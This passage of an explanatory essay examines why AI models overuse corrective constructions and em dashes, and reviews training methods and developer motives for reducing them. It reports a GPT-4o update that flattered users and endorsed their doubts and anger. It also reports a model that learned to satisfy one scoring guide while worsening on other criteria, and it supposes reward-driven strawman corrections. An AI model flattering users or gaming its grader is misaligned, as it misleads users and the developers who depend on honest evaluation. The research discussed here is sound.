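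Promotional text is less predictable. Its rate climbs from 68.5 to 96.0 with the adapter at a quarter of full strength, falls to 7.7 at three quarters, and then rises to 14.1 at full strength. Boggia takes the first rise as evidence that a weakened adapter can disturb a genre before correcting it. That is plausible, because a model's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights, but each genre's figure comes from only twelve texts.

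Boggia measured only the rate of corrections. Boggia thought the texts looked coherent and on topic, but did not test whether they kept their meaning or still made the corrections a reader would need. An automatic test would be hard to build, because the usual similarity scores are poor at detecting small changes of meaning. Boggia also did not retrain the much larger commercial models where the habit is strongest, and the method may work differently on them.

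### Training on single tokens

Paech and colleagues also use their filter, which backtracks when a banned phrase appears, to produce training data. Their method, final-token preference optimization (FTPO), trains the model only at the points where a banned pattern is about to begin.

The process starts with a list of words and phrases the model overuses. The model writes 2,000 stories, and a program divides the frequency of each word and short phrase in them by its frequency in human writing. In stories by Google's Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" was about 85,500 times as frequent as in human text. The phrase "heart hammered ribs", counted without common function words, was 1,192 times as frequent.

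The filter then runs while the model writes more stories. Each time the filter backtracks, it records a training example containing the text so far, the rejected token, and acceptable alternatives that the model had given a reasonably high probability. In one example from Paech and colleagues, the text is "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara", and the alternatives are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". The program also compares the new stories with human writing and adds any newly overused patterns to the list.

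Training adjusts the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to tokens before converting them to probabilities. A token that leads another by 2 points is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. FTPO minimizes the sum of three terms. The first penalizes each alternative that does not lead the rejected token by a margin m:

penalty = ln(1 + e^(m − lead))

With the default margin of 2, an alternative that trails by 2 points has a penalty of about 4.0, and one that leads by 1 point has a penalty of about 1.3. Once the lead reaches 2 points, the penalty switches off, so training stops strengthening a preference the model has already learned.

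The other two terms protect the rest of the model. One penalizes changes in the scores of the rejected token and its alternatives, but only beyond a small range. The other penalizes any change in the remaining tokens' scores. Both use scores rather than probabilities because probabilities must add up to 1. If "Nadia" becomes more probable, something else must become less probable, and a penalty on changed probabilities would change unrelated scores to compensate.

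These protections were necessary. In a test with Gemma, the normal settings left the writing score at about 68 out of 100, the same as the original model's. Without the cutoff at the margin, the score fell to 20 and the model began repeating single words. Without the penalty on the rejected token and its alternatives, the score fell to 40. Making that penalty eight times as strong preserved the writing quality but removed only 56 percent of the banned patterns.

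Paech and colleagues also trained Gemma by DPO on the same data. The table compares the results for lists of 2,000 and 8,000 banned patterns.

| Version of Gemma 3 12B | Patterns removed | Long-story score | Variety of vocabulary | Math test | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 51.3 | 100 | 88.8% | 59.0% |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 47.5 | 101 | 87.6% | 55.9% |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 52.3 | 95 | 88.9% | 59.2% |
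| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 36.6 | 91 | 84.7% | 54.1% |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 26.9 | 74 | 86.4% | 57.1% |

FTPO removed more of the patterns than DPO with the shorter list and about as many with the longer one, and it did much less damage to long stories. Some of DPO's damage came from a weak drift penalty. Raising the penalty, β, from 0.1 to 1 almost eliminated the loss of quality with a list of 1,000 patterns, but DPO then removed only 75 percent of them, compared with 94 percent for FTPO.

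FTPO also removed 89 percent of the patterns on a list for Mistral Small, another open model. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in the study, was more easily damaged, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer, and the reduction was 66 percent. Language models judged the writing in all these tests, and Paech and colleagues call for repeating the tests with human raters.

The results concern words and phrases. Counting fixed phrases doesn't detect "It's not X, it's Y", because X and Y change each time, so someone has to write a search pattern by hand. Paech and colleagues did this for the filter, but they don't report testing FTPO on such patterns. Training a model to avoid this construction would also be cruder than training it to avoid "Elara". The rejected token would often be "not", and the model would have to learn to avoid that word before the sentence shows whether a correction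 is coming or whether the correction is justified.

A high removal rate can also conceal a new habit. Suppose that 30 of 100 characters in a set of stories are called Elara and the others all have different names. The chance that two characters picked at random share a name is

(30 × 29) / (100 × 99) ≈ 8.8%

If training replaces every Elara with a Mira, it removes the banned name entirely, but this chance is still 8.8 percent. Mozo Quesada and colleagues applied the same measure to 44,782 stories by 20 models. They banned a fixed list of names without retraining the models, and the repetition shifted to new names. The second round of counting in FTPO's pipeline should catch some of these replacements, though a third set of overused names could follow.

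### Learning from authors' prose

Fine-tuning can also give the model a different style to imitate, without a list of things to avoid. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. They had GPT-4o describe what happened in each excerpt, then trained a separate copy of it for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's own words.

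They compared the results with passages by 28 writers from leading American creative writing programs, imitating the same authors. These writers also served as expert readers, but didn't judge their own work or know which passages came from a model. When GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had only a prompt with sample passages, the experts strongly preferred the human writing. With fine-tuning, the estimated probability of preferring the AI passage for writing quality was 58 percent for experts and 70 percent for college-educated general readers. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a related experiment, also reports that fine-tuning reversed experts' preference for human writing.

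Fine-tuning removed most signs of machine authorship. Pangram's detector flagged 97 percent of the passages from prompted models and 3 percent of those from fine-tuned models. Before fine-tuning, the density of clichés accounted for about 16 percent of the link between a passage's detector score and the experts' dislike of it. Afterwards it accounted for about 1 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author. Models fine-tuned on authors who had written more did no better.

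The two conditions were not perfectly matched, since the prompted passages came from three models and covered 50 authors. Chakrabarty and colleagues also did not report the rate of corrections or em dashes, so the study can't show that those habits went away. But it shows that a modest set of example answers can change the style of a large commercial model. Most of the other retraining experiments used open models.

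A separate model for each author is less useful for a general assistant. If millions of people received emails in one novelist's voice, they would soon recognize that novelist's habits too. The passages were also no longer than 450 words, too short to show whether a model would overuse an author's favorite devices across a whole book.

### Rewards based on expert writing

If reward causes these patterns, the most direct fix is a grader that doesn't prefer a model's style. Current graders are far from this. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed a section from a good research paper, had a model write a replacement, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol which version was better. The judges chose the model's version 63.5 to 84.6 percent of the time. With a scoring guide that GPT-5.6 had helped to create, the model's version always scored higher.

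The initial guides listed everything in the paper that a section should mention. This rewarded models for summarizing the whole paper in each section and penalized human experts for leaving things out. Li and colleagues therefore had another model repeatedly revise the instructions for writing the guides, until the experts' sections scored above the model's. On papers held back for checking, the experts' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The revised guides favored concise writing and careful selection.

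Li and colleagues then used the guides as the reward for training Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. In small blind comparisons, they preferred the trained model to the original in 16 of 18 sections of their own papers and in 19 of 20 story continuations. Wikipedia articles improved much less, perhaps because the grader was too weak.

A fixed scoring guide soon stops working. After one round of training on research papers, the model scored 11.0 on the guides it had trained with, on a scale that sets the human score at 10. On a second set, designed to catch its remaining faults, it scored 7.0, down from 10.4 before training. The model had learned to satisfy one set of criteria while getting worse on others, so Li and colleagues trained it again with both sets.

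Rewarding better prose also produced new excesses. The table shows what happened to three simple features of the stories.

| Feature | Human authors | Original model | Guide as reward | Guide plus style count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Dashes per 100 words | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

With the guide alone, the model wrote sentences that were far too long and used too many semicolons. The last column shows the effect of adding a reward computed by a short program, which compares features such as sentence length and semicolon frequency with those of the human author's continuation. This brought both close to the human figures without lowering the score from the guide. A developer could add the rate of corrections to the program, which would then penalize a model for making too few as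 well as too many.

The result would depend on whose writing the program used for comparison. These stories came from public-domain books, and their authors used 5.4 dashes per 1,000 words, about nine times Pew's figure for em dashes on web pages at the start of 2023. A model that matched the books would use far too many dashes in an ordinary email.

### How many corrections should remain

Boggia recommends calibration, which means matching a model's rate of corrections to the human rate for each genre. A rate of zero is the easiest target to train for, and Boggia's adapter nearly reached it, but some corrections are useful, such as the one for the user who had replaced a processor to no effect.

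Calibration is the better target, but the rate alone doesn't determine which corrections remain. In the study by Peng and colleagues, GPT used the Mandarin construction 4.59 times per 10,000 characters and people used it 0.94 times. Suppose that 45.9 percent of GPT's uses were needed and 52.8 percent were unneeded, the shares for all five models together. If training removed uses at random until GPT matched the human rate, it would make

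needed corrections: 0.94 × 0.459 ≈ 0.43

unneeded corrections: 0.94 × 0.528 ≈ 0.50

The corresponding figures for people are about 0.60 and 0.31. The model would match people's total but still make more unneeded corrections and fewer needed ones.

A better grader has to judge whether the context calls for each correction, as Peng and colleagues recommend. Researchers have made models less wordy by subtracting the effect of length from the reward, but a similar flat penalty on corrections would discourage good and bad ones alike. Since the judges that Peng and colleagues tested didn't distinguish between the two, a developer could build the reward from the questions in the paper's decision tree. But the model might then learn to bring up a mistaken idea just to reject it.

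Human annoyance would be hard to use as a reward, because the two readers who labeled uses of "rather than" for Zamaraeva and colleagues rarely objected to the same ones. A grader trained on one person's reactions would miss most of what bothers someone else.

A grader also has to see enough text to notice repetition. Suppose that a correction adds 0.3 to the quality of the answer it appears in, but that a person who reads ten answers loses 0.1 for every pair of answers that both contain one. If k of the ten answers contain a correction, the total effect is

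0.3k − 0.1 × k(k − 1)/2

A grader that evaluates each answer separately will favor a correction in all ten, which gives a total of −1.5. The best total is 0.6, with corrections in three or four answers. Removing every correction gives a total of zero, which is better than keeping all ten but worse than keeping three or four.

Some training methods already grade several texts together. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes DivLM, which trains a model further on creative writing, then uses reinforcement learning to reward variety across a group of stories. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) instead fine-tunes a model on short passages marked as creative so that it learns where in a text to vary its writing.

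A reward for variety could reduce corrections only if the grader counted their different forms as the same pattern. Otherwise a model could earn the reward by writing "not just bread" in one answer, "more than bread" in the next and "a tradition, not a product" in a third.

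## Why developers may leave the patterns in place

A grader that recognizes unneeded corrections would take some work to build, but companies already have simpler ways to make a pattern less common. Their own statements only partly explain why they haven't used them on every pattern that annoys readers. The other explanations are inferences by outsiders.

### What the companies have said

Most of the public statements come from OpenAI. In July 2025, the podcaster Theo Von asked Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, why ChatGPT used so many dashes. In the exchange, which 99% Invisible replayed, Altman said that a team at OpenAI works out what the model's personality should be, and that "a lot of users like em dashes, so we added more". He now thought there were too many and said, "We should fix that." Altman didn't explain how OpenAI had added them, and 99% Invisible doubts that his explanation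 was complete.

The fix Altman announced in November 2025 helped only users whose custom instructions forbade em dashes. ChatGPT still used them by default, as heise online pointed out.

OpenAI has given similar advice about the corrective construction. Laurentia Romaniuk, a product manager for model behavior, acknowledged to Oremus in 2026 that ChatGPT uses it too often and that this can feel formulaic. Romaniuk said the company was working on ways to broaden the chatbot's repertoire, and that users could try custom instructions in the meantime. Anthropic and Google did not respond to Oremus's requests for an interview.

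Altman has also admitted to neglecting writing more generally. At a town hall for developers in January 2026, someone raised complaints that GPT-5.2's prose was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of the older GPT-4.5. "I think we just screwed that up," Altman replied, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had "limited bandwidth" and had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. This is direct evidence that writing was a low priority for one model, though Altman did not mention any particular pattern.

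### What users choose in a quick comparison

Altman's remark about em dashes supports the theory that companies keep these patterns because users like them, at least at first. Similarly, the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Fortune, thought that flattering answers probably win side-by-side comparisons, but that users hate flattery once it is everywhere. Piper was commenting on an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

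OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided to release the update. Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts try the model by hand, and gave it to a small number of users. It then checked those users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how they used the model. The automated tests of this update generally looked good and the users seemed to like it, but some of the experts thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later concluded that this was the wrong decision.

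Corrections do far less harm than flattery, but a company that judges new models this way could easily let them multiply. A test that compares a new version with the current one will miss a habit that both share, and it may also miss a slight increase. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If each of five updates raised the rate of some pattern by 30 percent, the total increase would be

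1.3^5 ≈ 3.7 times

Users might never notice a difference between one version and the next, and the company might never ask them to compare the last version with the first.

Some evidence from inside a laboratory suggests that popular rankings reward a style developers dislike. Lambert, who works on the open OLMo models, writes in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid* that many on the team thought models with lower scores on AlpacaEval and LMArena suited their needs better. Both rankings depend on comparisons between answers. Lambert finds the accepted style of chatbots "a bit cringe", but a company that wants to rank highly has a reason to keep it.

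Users also disagree about style. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week and that a single default "can't capture every preference". That is a good argument for offering custom instructions, but a weaker one for a default that uses a construction many times as often as people do, since most users will never change the settings.

### Tests that miss a change of style

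A new model with worse prose can still do well on every test its developer runs. Some faults show up as a falling test score, but OpenAI says its models' goblin habit did not, so users and employees had to notice it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which announces a model with a less overbearing tone, says that problems of tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks".

Companies can ask people to judge the writing, but they may not trust the answers or ask good questions. In an Interconnects essay on the flattery episode, Lambert writes that relying on qualitative judgments "feels risky" because it is hard to tell exactly what is wrong with a model. The journalist Jasmine Sun talked to people who grade AI writing for a living. In *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors* (2026), she reports that one of them, who evaluated writing for the data company Scale AI, had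 to count exclamation marks to assess tone and grade fan fiction on its "factuality".

Sun considers this the easiest obstacle to overcome. Chakrabarty had literary agents, professors and writing students draw up 14 criteria for short stories, such as whether a plot turn is both surprising and appropriate. Experts who used the criteria largely agreed with one another.

Counting a familiar phrase is much easier than judging a story. The industry study *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) identified nearly 13,000 words, phrases and patterns that AI models overused, and found that GPT-6 Astra made corrections about 12 times as often as people. If a marketing agency can measure this, so can the company that makes the model. Testing whether each correction was needed would be harder, but a company could start by tracking the rate. The lack of a standard test is therefore better evidence that developers give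 the problem low priority than that it is difficult to measure.

### Cost and competing priorities

Lambert gives the most detailed argument that the causes are economic. During preference training, style competes with helpfulness, honesty and other goals that are easier to measure. The people who write training examples often earn a fixed amount per example, which discourages them from spending time on richer answers. Most users want information quickly, and much of the text that AI agents produce will go unread. Lambert concludes that no company is willing to give up any math or coding ability for slightly better prose.

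Lambert's example is GPT-4.5, which wrote a little better than other models, but OpenAI soon withdrew it because it was slow and expensive to run. In Read Max's *Will A.I. writing ever be good?*, the journalist Max Read agrees that demand for distinctive prose is too low to pay for the training, and adds that nobody has really tried to build a great writing model. Every's *I Tried the AI Model Built to Fix AI Writing* (2026) also suggests that large companies find coding more lucrative. But the model it reviews, from a new lab that did focus on writing, was less predictable and not necessarily better, so money is probably not the only obstacle.

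These arguments are about producing excellent prose, but making fewer unneeded corrections is a much smaller goal. A model that writes mediocre fiction could still stop writing "not just" in every other paragraph. GPT-4.5 was expensive because of its size, and cutting corrections would not require a larger model, so its price is a poor guide to the cost of doing so.

A company could also address the patterns in a round of training it already planned, rather than pay for a separate one. Each of OpenAI's major updates to GPT-4o, for example, included new post-training that combined many small changes, each tested separately. Adding one more change would mainly take staff time, plus whatever the company spent on new examples or graders.

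The risk of side effects is a better reason for caution. In April 2025, OpenAI combined several changes that each looked beneficial, and its early assessment was that together they may have made the model too flattering. In experiments on open models, some methods of removing phrases also made long stories much worse. A company might reasonably decide that fixing a mildly annoying construction isn't worth the risk just before a release, but that doesn't explain why it would make the same decision for every release.

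In *I wrote an AI textbook*, a 2026 Interconnects essay about long nonfiction, Lambert expresses surprise that models have improved so little at writing while becoming superhuman at coding and mathematics. Lambert thinks writing isn't "just ignored" but is also difficult and lacks good training data. Automatic checks greatly reduced the errors that build up in long calculations and programs, but there is no equivalent check for a chapter.

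### Whether companies want their text to be recognizable

Another suggested reason is that companies benefit when people can recognize AI writing, since developers may want to keep it out of their future training data. Oremus notes that chatbot clichés make AI writing easier to tell apart from human writing. Elyas Masrour, an engineer at the detection company Pangram, told Oremus that the specific markers keep changing but that AI text has not become harder to detect.

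There is no evidence that any company leaves a pattern in place to make its models' writing easier to detect. OpenAI worked to help users get rid of em dashes, and this made ChatGPT's writing harder for an ordinary reader to spot. Detection software would also still have many other patterns to use if developers removed the corrective construction. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 still used 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns at least twice as often as people did.

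### Patterns that have faded

Developers can evidently change some habits. In Druck's comparison, Claude Opus 5 used 2.92 em dashes per 1,000 words, close to the human rate, while Opus 5.5 used 0.015. Both models received the same prompt, which did not tell them to avoid typical AI phrases, so an instruction in the prompt can't explain the difference.

The same thing happened in another Claude model. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asked two versions of Claude Fable the same 900 questions in English with no system prompt. According to 爱范儿's *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026), a Chinese news report, Fable 5.1 used an average of 6.4 em dashes per answer, while Fable 5.2 used about one in every 20 answers. The newer model's answers were also 43 percent shorter, but that alone would have left

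6.4 × 0.57 ≈ 3.6 em dashes per answer

Druck told Franzen that developers probably have "targeted evals" for well-known patterns, but called this a guess. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that testers found the new models clearer than earlier ones. The company has not explained the steep fall in em dashes, which looks deliberate, although training for short, direct answers could have contributed. The fall did not make the model seem more natural, since Artificial Analysis estimated that the newer version of Fable had a 25 percent chance of beating the older one on naturalness. A company that removes a notorious pattern may therefore see little improvement in its overall ratings.

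OpenAI acted deliberately against creature words, but the decline of "delve" is weaker evidence that companies intervene. Oremus credits companies' efforts to refine their models, but the word may have faded because raters came to dislike it. OpenAI's investigation of creature words also gave its researchers new tools for tracing a habit to its source, which they could use when making corrections.

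Corrections have so far outlasted the other patterns. GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88 percent less often than people did before ChatGPT, and a group of well-known AI expressions 29 percent less often, yet it made far more corrections than people do. This is consistent with a company fixing whatever is easiest. An em dash is a single punctuation mark with obvious substitutes, while a correction can take many forms, and some are useful.

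OpenAI may also have been slow to see corrections as a fault. The GPT-5.3 Instant announcement promises fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." and prints old and new answers side by side. In an answer about baseball, the older GPT-5.2 Instant's text describes a player's contract as "not just a signing" and then as a signal. The new answer, which OpenAI presents as better, also uses a correction. It says that a signing "isn't just about the Dodgers getting better" and then explains what it is about. One pair of answers can't show how often either model used corrections, but OpenAI chose this pair to advertise an improvement in style.

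### What would tell the reasons apart

Romaniuk's statement is evidence that OpenAI is willing to reduce corrections. GPT-6 Astra came out about two months later with the habit still strong, but that doesn't prove the statement insincere, because the model's training may already have been too far along, as GPT-5.5's was when OpenAI found the cause of the goblins. If several later models showed no improvement, that would be harder to excuse. Anthropic and Google have made no comparable statements to test.

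A company's internal records could show why it left the pattern in place. If the company was unwilling to change it, the records might describe a version of the model that made fewer corrections and did equally well on other tests, along with a decision to reject that version because users preferred the old style. If the problem was too difficult, the records would contain a series of failed attempts, in which training might have left the rate unchanged, replaced one form of correction with another, or reduced corrections only by damaging other abilities. If the problem was a low priority, the records would contain complaints from users and staff but hardly any attempts to act on them, and perhaps no regular count of the pattern.

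A company could also test whether its users want the corrections by giving one group the usual model and another a version that makes fewer corrections but is otherwise as similar as possible. Both groups would choose between single answers at the start, use their assigned model for several weeks, and then rate its writing as a whole. If people chose answers with corrections at first but the group with fewer corrections rated its model higher at the end, the company would know that its quick comparisons were misleading. If the usual model still got higher ratings, the company would have a good reason to leave the habit alone.
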